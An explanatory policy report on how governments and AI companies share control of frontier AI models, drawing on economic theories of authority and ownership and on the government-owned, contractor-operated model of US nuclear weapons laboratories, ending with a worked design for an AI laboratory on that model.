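# Mixed state–company control of frontier AI through partnerships, contracts and compulsion

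## What mixed control means and how to see who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, including the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and own these models. Governments buy them, test them, help pay for the data centers they run on, and sometimes order a company to withhold one. Mixed control means that a state and a private company can each make some of the decisions about a frontier AI system.

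In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1. Anthropic owned the models throughout, but the government's order led it to stop selling them for a time.

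### Between private and nationalized

Nationalization usually means that a government takes over the ownership and control of a private business. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, holding that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profit. Adam Thierer opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and treats such calls as something every major technological revolution brings out. Most of what governments do with AI companies lies between these two positions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from the time of the June shutdown, frames the question as one of custody, release, access and the final say, and treats seizure of a company as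 only the far end of a continuum.

At the near end of that continuum, a government agency buys a model on roughly the terms any business customer gets, and the company's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model, binds the agency too. A conditional contract adds terms. The state may want a version for secret networks, and the company may want to rule out certain uses. Under public financing, the state pays for some of what is needed to produce models, such as a computing site, and can ask for something in return. Licensing applies even to companies that sell nothing to the state, because they need permission before they train, export or release models. A compulsory order requires a company to do something or stop doing it, with penalties if it doesn't comply.

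In the next group of forms, the state owns part of the company. It may hold an ordinary minority stake or a golden share, which is a small holding that carries vetoes or board rights out of proportion to its size. At the far end of the range, the state owns the company outright. The United States did this with the railroad company Conrail in 1976 and took partial ownership of General Motors in 2009.

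This order follows legal form, which is a poor guide to power. A state with a silent ten percent stake may have less say over a model than a state that owns nothing but can revoke a license. One company can also occupy several points in the order at once, as the large American developers roughly do in late 2026. The Cairo Review reported that by June their models were running in classified environments, several of them had agreed to voluntary testing by the Commerce Department, and a new executive order offered a voluntary 30-day channel for government access before release. On September 29, company heads and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

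Two years earlier, *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, gave that name to a process in which a government steadily increases its control over AI companies through many partial measures, without taking full ownership. The paper contrasts this with a forecast much discussed at the time, that the US government would gather all frontier research into a new Manhattan Project. It lists thirteen sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Government oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring tools to permanent officials inside the company, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

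Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons to expect this instead of a takeover. Policymakers would fear that the country would lose its lead if competition ended. The parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each and had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of the business, so a seizure would meet huge legal and political resistance. And partial measures would probably give the state what it wanted. A reader commenting on *Soft Nationalization* objected that these sounded like obstacles to nationalizing a normal technology, and that a government that had become very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would find a way around them. A reply from the authors' side said that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

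Events so far in 2026 fit the gradual picture, but they do not refute the objection, because no government has yet acted with as much alarm as the reader had in mind.

### Six decision rights

Control of a model can be divided into decision rights, each of which is the effective power to settle one question about the model. The table lists six of these rights and, for each, a measure from *Soft Nationalization* that would shift it toward the state.

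| Decision right | The question it settles | A measure that would shift it to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which models does the company build, how large, and for what? | Government approval before training runs above a set size |
| Custody | Who holds the model weights and the computing power? | State ownership of major computing clusters |
| Release | Who gets the model, and when? | A government agency as the sole distributor |
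| Permitted use | What may users do with it? | Licenses for particular applications |
| Halting | Who can stop training or switch the model off? | A required switch in the hands of a federal agency |
| Staffing | Who may work on it, and who leads? | Security clearances, travel limits, approval of executives |

Custody of a model means holding its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch how customers use it, change it or withdraw it. Once the company puts a copy on a network that somebody else runs, it may have the right to halt that copy but no practical way to do so. Often a cloud company is involved too, because many developers depend on the data centers of a few large providers. The Cairo Review predicts that developers, cloud providers and governments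 will come to share control over release.

The rights can move separately, and a measure aimed at one can affect others. The June order restricted who could have access, which is a matter of release. It also affected staffing, because some of the people it shut out worked for Anthropic, and in practice it led to a halt.

### Formal authority and effective control

You can look up who has the right to decide in a statute, a contract or a share register, but that person may not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often have little control over it. The board may follow the executives, who may approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

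Their explanation turns on information. A superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several, and at the outset neither can tell the projects apart. With effort, the superior learns what each is worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate with probability $e$. An informed superior takes her own favorite, worth $B$ to her. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate suggests. That is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. After subtracting the cost of her effort, $g_P(E)$, she can expect

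$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

Suppose the superior has a 20 percent chance of being informed and the subordinate 90 percent. The superior then makes her own choice in 20 cases out of 100 and approves the subordinate's in 72. In the remaining 8, neither knows enough to act. She has the formal authority to overrule him every time, but he makes most of the decisions. Overload and urgency increase his share.

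A government that reviews AI models is in much the same position as the superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory, though it is not the company's boss. In November 2025 the think tank CNAS judged that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An office that can block a model, but can learn about it only from the developer's own tests, will mostly approve what the developer proposes. Giving the office more formal power may not help, because in the theory a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's tells her less when she has the last word. He expects her to use what she learns against him.

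Control also depends on what each side would lose by refusing the other. A company that refuses a government request can lose contracts, and the Cairo Review notes that the leading developers also need government support for chips, power and permits. A government that rejects a company's terms may have to do without the best model available, which is a greater loss once its cyber units and military planners rely on it. The side that would lose less from a break gets its way more often than one would expect from the documents.

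### Residual control and the unforeseen case

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on the observation that contracts leave things out. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Because it is impractical to write down every contingency, somebody must hold the residual rights, and owning an asset means holding them. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

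The two will probably strike a deal and print the books. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, so he gets a better price. Both sides expect this, which affects how much each invests in the relationship beforehand. Buying a supplier can therefore backfire. The supplier's manager, now an employee, loses the bargaining position that made his effort profitable. And the new owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it would be useful, because residual rights are by definition the ones nobody could spell out in advance.

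An AI model can take the place of the press in this example. An agency contracts for a model to translate and summarize documents. Halfway through the contract, the company ships an update, and the model turns out to be good at finding exploitable flaws in software, which neither side had foreseen. No clause in the contract covers whether the agency may use the model against a rival's networks, or whether the company may remove the ability. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can block the use immediately and argue about it afterwards. If the weights are on the agency's closed network, the agency can go ahead, and the company can only withhold the next update or go to court.

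The parties can't list the unforeseen cases, but they can agree on who will decide them. The agency decides most of them if the contract allows it every lawful use, while the company decides them if the contract ties the agency to a usage policy that the company may rewrite. A dispute over such a clause can therefore matter more than a dispute over any particular use.

Surprises of this sort are plausible. As of June 2026, Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from general release because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Only selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software had access. The Cairo Review argued that Anthropic had in effect conceded the premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

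Two qualifications matter when one of the parties is a state. The first is that the state can override a contract. Grossman and Hart remark that an owner keeps the rights he has not given away, except any that the government or somebody else has taken from him by force. This exception matters little to a printer and a publisher, but an AI company's residual control under a contract lasts only as long as the state does not use its legal powers. Using them takes time, brings lawsuits and loses the state goodwill. The second qualification is that enforcement is imperfect. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticizes this line of theory for tacitly assuming that residual rights are perfectly enforced, when in practice others can capture some of an asset's many attributes whenever measuring and policing them is expensive. Model weights look like a hard case of this, since they are cheap to copy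 and a copy's use on a closed network is difficult to observe.

### When a state should contract out

The same theory gives an answer to the older question of whether a government should hire a company for a task or do the work itself. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a manager who can put effort into cutting costs, $e$, and into improving quality, $i$. Cost cutting saves $c(e)$ but does damage $b(e)$ that no contract can cover. Quality work brings a net gain $\beta(i)$. Each kind of effort is at its best level for society when the benefit of one more unit, minus any damage, equals the cost of that unit: $c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$ and $\beta'(i) = 1$.

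A private contractor who owns the facility keeps the whole saving from a cut and ignores the damage, so he cuts too much, stopping only when $c'(e) = 1$. He must bargain with the government over payment for any improvement and gets half the gain, so he invests too little in improvements, stopping when $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i) = 1$. A public employee needs permission for both cuts and improvements. This restrains the harmful cuts, but he gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can replace him and keep his idea, so he does too little of both. Contracting out is therefore better where the contract or competition can contain the damage and where innovation matters a great deal, while running the service in-house is better where hidden corner-cutting does serious harm and there is little to invent.

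Their main application is prisons, and one case illustrates the damage term. A company called ESMOR ran an immigration detention center in New Jersey under a contract that specified the types of workers it should hire. Without breaching the contract, it hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

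Hart and colleagues place weapons production on the private side because innovation is enormously important there and a buyer can write performance requirements. They put foreign policy and the armed forces on the public side because a government changes its foreign policy often, and a private contractor could name his price at each renegotiation. On nuclear weapons, they argue that a state can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner, and by then it might be too late.

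Frontier AI has features of both groups. The pace of invention favours private developers, as does competition among them, because an agency with several suppliers depends less on any one of them. But performance requirements work for a missile because the buyer knows what a missile should do. A buyer can test a general-purpose model only on the tasks the buyer has thought of, and a specification would miss much of what a state would worry about, such as thin safety testing or an ability that appears after delivery. The point about timing is weaker here than for privately owned warheads, because a state with emergency powers doesn't have to wait for a breach. It still needs to know early that something is wrong, so the problem of information remains.

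Hart and colleagues add in a footnote that the right to run a facility may matter more than owning it. A government can own a prison and sell a company the right to run it for some years, during which the company has residual control. The United States has long separated ownership from operation in a similar way at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

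## Government-owned, contractor-operated nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories. The government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a company or university under contract employs the staff and manages the work. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories use this form. Of the three that specialize in weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, oversees all three. The form has lasted more than eighty years, which is one reason some people now propose it for frontier AI.

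### Wartime origins

When the Manhattan Project began, most American scientists worked for universities and private companies, and the Army had no quick way to hire them. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) describes how the University of California lent its scientific leadership in 1943 to a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists were to design the first atomic bomb. The university supplied the employees and managers, and the government owned everything they worked with. Under the same kind of arrangement, the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium production reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

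DuPont did not want to stay in the business, and General Electric took over at Hanford in 1946. The government owned the reactors throughout, so DuPont could leave without much disruption to the country's plutonium supply.

In 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took charge of the whole complex. Congress had debated at length whether civilians or the military should control weapons work, according to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*. The commission kept the contractors, which already employed the people who knew the work. Many of those people might have left if asked to become civil servants. Legislators allowed management contracts "to gain the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry," as quoted in the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The arrangement also kept the laboratories free of federal purchasing rules and salary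 scales, a purpose central to the Los Angeles Times' account of the system in *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*.

### Sandia without profit

Sandia began as the engineering division of Los Alamos and soon outgrew it. The commission wanted an industrial firm to run it, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, suggested the telephone company AT&T. On May 13, 1949, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering him the chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest." When Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson on May 30, according to Sandia Lab News (2019), Wilson raised the government's pending antitrust suit against the company. He also said he would prefer to take no profit and no fee. Presumably he didn't want AT&T to seem to profit from a government that was accusing it of monopoly.

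A subsidiary of AT&T's manufacturing arm took over Sandia on November 1, 1949, and AT&T was still running it on a no-profit, no-fee basis when Furman (1988) wrote the contract's legal history, *Contracting in the National Interest*. AT&T did gain non-exclusive rights to technology that Sandia developed. But the government could not reward or punish the company by adjusting its fee. It depended on AT&T's sense of duty and concern for its reputation, and AT&T was free to leave when the contract expired.

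Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, replaced AT&T as Sandia's contractor on October 1, 1993. By then, the Los Angeles Times had reported that the government was increasing its direct oversight of the laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* stresses that little changed inside Sandia.

### Security failures and competition at Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for about six decades, and the government opened the contract to competitors only after a series of scandals. In 1999 a House committee reported that China had stolen design information on American thermonuclear warheads, and it identified the weapons laboratories as a main source. How much China had gained remained in dispute. Investigators also found that Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, had copied weapons codes to an unclassified network and to portable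 tapes. The case against him largely collapsed, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling defense information, but the laboratory had still failed to stop a cleared employee from moving some of its most sensitive files.

A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman praised the laboratories' science, condemned their security and judged the Energy Department unable to reform itself. Congress responded by creating the NNSA, which opened in March 2000. Under the new law, only the energy secretary and NNSA officials could direct the weapons contractors. Legislators hoped a single chain of command would end conflicting orders from the rest of the department.

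Two hard drives holding weapons data disappeared at Los Alamos in 2000 and turned up behind a photocopier. In July 2004 the director, Peter Nanos, halted nearly all work at the laboratory after a laser had injured a student's eye and two classified disks seemed to have gone missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Some operations stayed shut for months.

By then the energy secretary had decided, after a purchasing scandal, to put the contract out for bids. NNSA awarded it to Los Alamos National Security, LLC, on December 21, 2005, according to the agency's *New LANL Contract Documents*. The company's partners included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel. The fee on offer was many times what the university had earned alone.

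A larger fee also meant the government could withhold more. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico, which then stayed closed for almost three years. NNSA withheld roughly nine-tenths of the fee the company could have earned that year. The contract papers in NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* include a notice that cut the fixed part of the fee and took back an extension the company had already earned. The company stopped running Los Alamos on November 1, 2018.

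Its successor, Triad National Security, belongs to the nonprofit research organization Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, which has had a share in every operator since 1943. Nobody protested the award, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*. NNSA could have extended Triad's first term one year at a time as a reward for good work. Instead, it exercised all five one-year options at once, extending the contract to November 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*.

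### How the contract works

Triad runs Los Alamos under a management and operating contract, the standard form for Department of Energy laboratories. The contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, leaves Triad with very little property. The government owns the laboratory, and Triad may not buy or lease real estate for it without written authorization from the contracting officer, the federal official with power to bind the government. Inventions are an exception, because since the 1980s federal law has let universities and other nonprofit operators take title to many of the inventions their staff make, while the government keeps a free license. The department can keep title to inventions that come out of weapons programs.

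The government also reimburses Triad's allowable costs, and in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it committed about $4.2 billion to the contract. Triad's owners profit only through the fee. That year, the fixed part was about $25.9 million, including $3.6 million for work funded by other agencies and outside customers. Triad could earn up to $28.5 million more as an award fee, which depends on NNSA's annual grades. It earned 89 percent of that maximum, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

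| Goal | Award fee at stake, FY2025 | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $10.0 million | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | 98% |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.3 million | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | 75% |
| Leadership | $4.3 million | 93% |

Altogether Triad earned about $51 million, or 1.2 percent of what the government committed. The result was similar a year earlier, when it earned $50.4 million of a possible $52.9 million (Robbins, 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*). NNSA alone decides the award. It also sets the goals if the two sides can't agree, and it can revise them until 60 days before the end of the year.

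The contract fixed the size of the available fee years in advance, so Triad earns nothing extra when its budget grows, and it doesn't keep what it saves. Cost reimbursement removes the temptation to cut costs too deeply that Hart and colleagues saw in private contractors, but it also removes most of the financial reason to be frugal. The award fee restores only a little of that reason. NNSA found cost overruns and delays on many high-priority construction projects in 2025, and Triad's low grade for construction reduced its fee by about $1.1 million.

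The government also takes on the worst of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, paying the claims of people harmed. The Los Alamos contract adds a further indemnity for cases the act doesn't fully cover, such as emergency work on a suspected nuclear device abroad. This protection extends to Triad's owners, its main subcontractors and individual employees. Without it, a university would have to risk its endowment on the safe handling of plutonium for a modest fee. However, Triad's owners jointly guarantee that it will perform the contract.

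The federal government controls Triad's work through rules and on-site staff. NNSA has a field office at Los Alamos, and Triad must give the office's staff complete access to facilities, information and personnel. A list attached to the contract sets out the department's directives on safety, security and management that Triad must follow. The contracting officer can order all or part of the work to stop for 90 days, and must then either cancel the order or terminate that work. Any employee, federal or private, may stop work if there is imminent danger to life or health. NNSA can also reassign any of Triad's tasks to another contractor or to federal employees.

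Triad agreed that it would not be entitled to a bigger fee for changes the government makes on its own authority. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government holds nearly all the residual rights, since it owns the assets and can rewrite the job. The operator has the workforce and detailed knowledge of what goes on in the buildings.

Triad employs the laboratory's staff, and its contract expressly states that they do not work for the government. The laboratory director is also Triad's president. Triad formally hires and fires the director, but if it moves a director or another key manager out within three years of the appointment without written approval, it forfeits three years of that person's reimbursable salary and bonuses. A standard clause in the department's management contracts also allows the contracting officer, with the secretary's approval, to demand the removal of an employee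 whom the department considers incompetent, careless or insubordinate.

A laboratory can change operators with little disruption. Triad had four months and a fixed payment of $12.4 million to prepare its takeover in 2018. It inherited the previous company's subcontracts, permits, unpaid accounts and lawsuits, and must pass its own on to the next operator if NNSA tells it to. If it runs the laboratory on its owners' computer systems, it must make sure that a successor can take over the data. Most of the staff stay and get a new employer. The government can therefore dismiss the management of a weapons laboratory and keep the people who understand the weapons. This is perhaps the arrangement's greatest strength, and it would be hard to get from an ordinary supplier, which keeps its workforce when the contract ends.

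### Who decides what

Pit production illustrates this division of labor. A pit is the hollow plutonium core of a warhead's first stage, and the United States largely lost the ability to make pits after 1989. The president approves the size and make-up of the stockpile each year. Congress appropriates the money and has set a legal target of 80 new pits a year. NNSA divided production between Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Triad's contract then required the company to work out a schedule with NNSA for making 30 pits a year by 2026.

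The laboratory mostly decided how to reach that goal. Triad moved its plutonium building to round-the-clock shifts in April 2025, changed how it stored material and recovered a plutonium recycling method that the site had lost in 2013. Livermore, which is responsible for the design of the W87-1 warhead, used full-scale tests to judge whether the new pits were good enough for it. NNSA reported that the first pit accepted for the stockpile arrived almost three months early.

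The government can still intervene at any point. In July 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration paused some of the work at Los Alamos on converting plutonium to oxide, citing "administrative priorities." Triad, the contractor that runs the laboratory, ended the year with about 73 kilograms of oxide certified, against a target of 100.

The laboratories are responsible for technical judgment, which has at times given them influence over policy. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told President Carter that the country could not keep its weapons reliable without test explosions. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later took credit for turning Carter away from a complete test ban. Norris Bradbury, his predecessor, wrote to Carter with other experts that the weapons could be maintained without testing. As in the situation Aghion and Tirole describe, the president had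 formal authority but could hardly check either claim himself, so much depended on which experts reached him.

### The annual assessment of the stockpile

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so confidence in the stockpile rests on computation, smaller experiments and the judgment of specialists. President Clinton asked for a formal yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress later required it by law.

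The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* sets out the procedure. Each laboratory director assesses the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type the laboratory is responsible for. The commander of U.S. Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, makes a separate assessment. Each director must also appoint a red team of experts, with members from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. NNSA may also ask weapons designers from the rival laboratory to do their own calculations and experiments on a warhead.

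By December 1 the directors report to the energy secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of defense and energy officials. They must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, which test and why no alternative would work. They must also summarize the red teams' findings and identify anything that limits their ability to judge, so a director who lacks the necessary equipment or data can raise the problem in the report.

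By February 1 the secretaries of energy and defense must send each report to the president "without change," though they may attach comments. The president forwards the reports to Congress by March 15. If he does not, the directors and the head of Strategic Command brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30.

The law thus lets an employee of a private contractor communicate with Congress, and neither the contractor nor the department can prevent it. An earlier wording of a companion provision, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, barred representatives of the president from acting against a laboratory director for giving individual views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress.

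This has limits. The secretaries could put pressure on a director before he or she writes anything, and the department still decides the laboratory's funding and its operator's fee. A director may also have reason to exaggerate problems, because problems bring in research money. The red teams help with this, but their members come from laboratories with similar interests. Outsiders can't easily judge the result because every submission is classified. No director is publicly known to have used the assessment to call for a test. That could mean that the weapons are sound, or that directors prefer to settle their doubts quietly.

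### Has oversight become a matter of checking boxes?

By the 2010s, several official reviews saw the oversight itself as part of the problem. A panel created by Congress and led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and the retired admiral Richard Mies reported in 2014 that the 2000 reform had failed. The panel said that NNSA had never become properly independent of the Energy Department and that the two had overlapping staffs. It also said that officials spent their time checking individual transactions and compliance with rules when they should have asked whether the laboratories were doing the job. It wanted to fold the agency back into a stronger department and replace award fees with fixed ones. Congress left NNSA semi-autonomous, and award fees remained in use, as Triad's contract shows.

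In 2015, a commission on all the Energy Department's laboratories reached the related conclusion that trust between the department and many of the laboratories had broken down. It recommended returning to the original arrangement, in which the government decides what it wants and the laboratory decides how to do it, in exchange for being open about its performance.

The Los Alamos contract offers some support for these complaints. Triad needs federal approval to spend more than $100,000 on a conference it sponsors. It may propose replacing a department rule with a good commercial standard, but it must wait for formal permission before using that standard. Such controls take time and have little to do with warheads. Their overall burden is harder to estimate because both reviews drew heavily on interviews with people inside the system, and laboratory managers have an interest in lighter supervision.

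Defenders of detailed rules can point out that most of the rules followed a failure, and that failures have continued. Even in a year it rated "Very Good," NNSA found that safety programs at Los Alamos worked unevenly at the worker level. Poor control of electrical equipment led to shocks. Workers in the plutonium building breached gloves, spread contamination and broke radiation protection procedures. The field office learned late about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and releases that Triad had to report to the state's environmental regulator.

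Late notice is a serious problem for proposals to loosen the rules, because the usual alternative to federal checking is a contractor assurance system, in which the operator measures its own performance and the government audits the measurements. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA lacked clear policy on how far to rely on these systems. A decade later NNSA judged that Triad's system still wasn't consistently transparent enough to depend on. NNSA has an interest in that finding, which justifies its own staff, but it gave specific examples, including corrective plans and analyses of causes that fell short after independent assessments had identified problems.

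More rules would not necessarily help, however. The drum that burst in 2014 contained an organic cat litter that reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. The workers who packed it were following a written procedure that called for the wrong kind of litter. An inspector who checked their work against the procedure would have found no error, because catching the mistake required enough knowledge of chemistry to question the procedure itself.

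The annual grades are a weak way to catch such things. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists eight contracts across the weapons complex, six of which earned about 91 or 92 percent of their fee. Graders probably settle on a comfortable number unless something goes badly wrong, although six very different sites may really have performed almost equally well. Triad carried out only five of ten planned experiments at the facility where it X-rays mock weapons as they implode, and still received 90 percent of the fee for its weapons work.

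Some of the worst weaknesses are on the government's side. GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high-risk federal activity since 1990. In January 2023 it reported that NNSA had neither a full cost estimate nor a complete schedule for pit production, one of NNSA's most expensive programs. Triad has since helped draw up a baseline schedule to 2050.

On this evidence, the critics are right about conferences and purchasing, where the rules protect against small losses and a laboratory could reasonably police itself. Their case is weaker for plutonium and classified data, where a mistake can close a repository for years and the operator has not yet shown that it will report its own problems promptly.

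## Running a frontier AI developer as a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory

Since 2024, several writers have suggested developing advanced AI in roughly the way the United States develops nuclear warheads, though most borrow only part of that arrangement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, comes closest to the full arrangement. Gladstone interviewed officials from dozens of departments and agencies about a national project to build superintelligence. It concluded that if one department oversaw the project, the Department of Energy would probably have to do it, since it has experience with supercomputers, energy and security.

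Most of the specialists Gladstone interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run the work day to day. The department would therefore oversee the project and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while existing AI companies supplied the technical skill. Gladstone also wanted the project to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if the AI looked too hard to control. How the project's results might reach the free market remained an open question.

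Schneier and Sanders would have the state act only if OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the financial markets. It would then split each company into a public research body resembling a national laboratory and data centers operated like water or electricity utilities. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would be paid in line with the civil service. The pay rule departs from the GOCO model, since the weapons laboratories use contractors partly to avoid federal salary scales. A Vanderbilt University plan for "public AI" also called for both public ownership and public operation. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) objected that the plan ignored the contractor-run model of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

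Other proposals keep private contractors but change who owns the facility or what work the contractors do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies jointly pay for a computing cluster. They might hire one lead contractor and subcontractors from several countries, as they did for the Joint Strike Fighter. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a federally funded research and development center, a private organization that works for one agency over the long term. It would advise the Commerce Department on matters such as export controls, which is different work from building frontier models.

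Participants in the workshop behind *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* estimated the chance that a US government-led project would be the first to build and acquire an advanced system labeled AIR-10, assuming that the first such system was American and arrived by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 percent, made up of 14 points for a government-led consortium, 9 for a single private contractor, 4 each for a government laboratory and a nationalized company, and 3 for legal compulsion. The ranking is more informative than the total, because the participants' average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

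### Company models inside the weapons laboratories

Part of such an arrangement already exists at Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). That May, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August the model was running on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studying plutonium aging among the model's uses.

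OpenAI presumably still owns the model, but the weights are on Venado, a government machine that Triad's employees operate. Venado isn't connected to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't monitor or withdraw the model remotely. OpenAI and the laboratory have to cooperate to update the model, because OpenAI has the new weights and the laboratory controls the machine.

It is less clear who controls how the model is used. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and consultations with its own researchers who hold security clearances, but it did not say whether the review could block a use. On a closed network, the company must rely on those researchers, and on what the laboratories tell them, to learn what the model is doing. The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to a secure network, and the move cut off a number of scientific projects. The laboratory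 still depends on OpenAI for newer models. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it."

Sandia also has a more ordinary arrangement for sensitive unclassified questions. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate instance of ChatGPT that the laboratory set up in its own part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This gives the laboratory some privacy, but a supplier could withdraw the model much more easily than if it ran on the laboratory's own machines.

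In both cases, OpenAI supplies a model to laboratories that other contractors run. The Genesis Mission, a federal program begun in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' computers and data with AI, has extended such partnerships. OpenAI's memorandum with the Department of Energy leaves the terms of particular projects to later agreements (OpenAI, 2025, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). But the program has no mechanism for bringing in the companies' own development of frontier models, according to an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal.

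### A design worked through

Congress could go further by having the Energy Department own a secure site with enough computing power to train the strongest models, along with the weights of every model trained there. An existing AI company would create a subsidiary to run the site under a management and operating contract, and the department would reimburse the subsidiary's costs and pay it a fee. The parent company could keep training models on its own machines and selling them, up to a capability limit set by the department. It could also sell products derived from the site's models if the department agreed.

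The department already has some contract language for this. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the operating contract of a physics laboratory in Illinois, includes a clause on work under one Genesis Mission funding call. The clause counts weights among the "AI artifacts" created or used in a project. For proprietary projects, the partners must normally agree before work begins on who gets which rights in the new artifacts. The government gets an irrevocable license to the data delivered to it, but companies can usually have their results kept confidential for up to five years.

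For two years after a project ends, a company also needs permission to give its unpublished data to a foreign-controlled firm. This rule does not cover an open-source license to the general public, so a company could release its results to everyone without the permission it would need to share them with one French firm. That exception may suit ordinary science, but a contract for the strongest models would have to restrict public release too, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

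The six decision rights might then be divided as follows.

| Decision right | The state | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets yearly goals and approves each large training run | Chooses the methods and carries out the run |
| Custody | Owns the site and the weights, and must countersign any copy that leaves | Handles the weights from day to day |
| Release | Decides | Proposes releases and supplies test results |
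| Permitted use | Sets the rules for government users | Sets the rules for customers of the products it sells |
| Halting | Can stop any work at the site | Can stop dangerous work at the site, but not copies on military networks |
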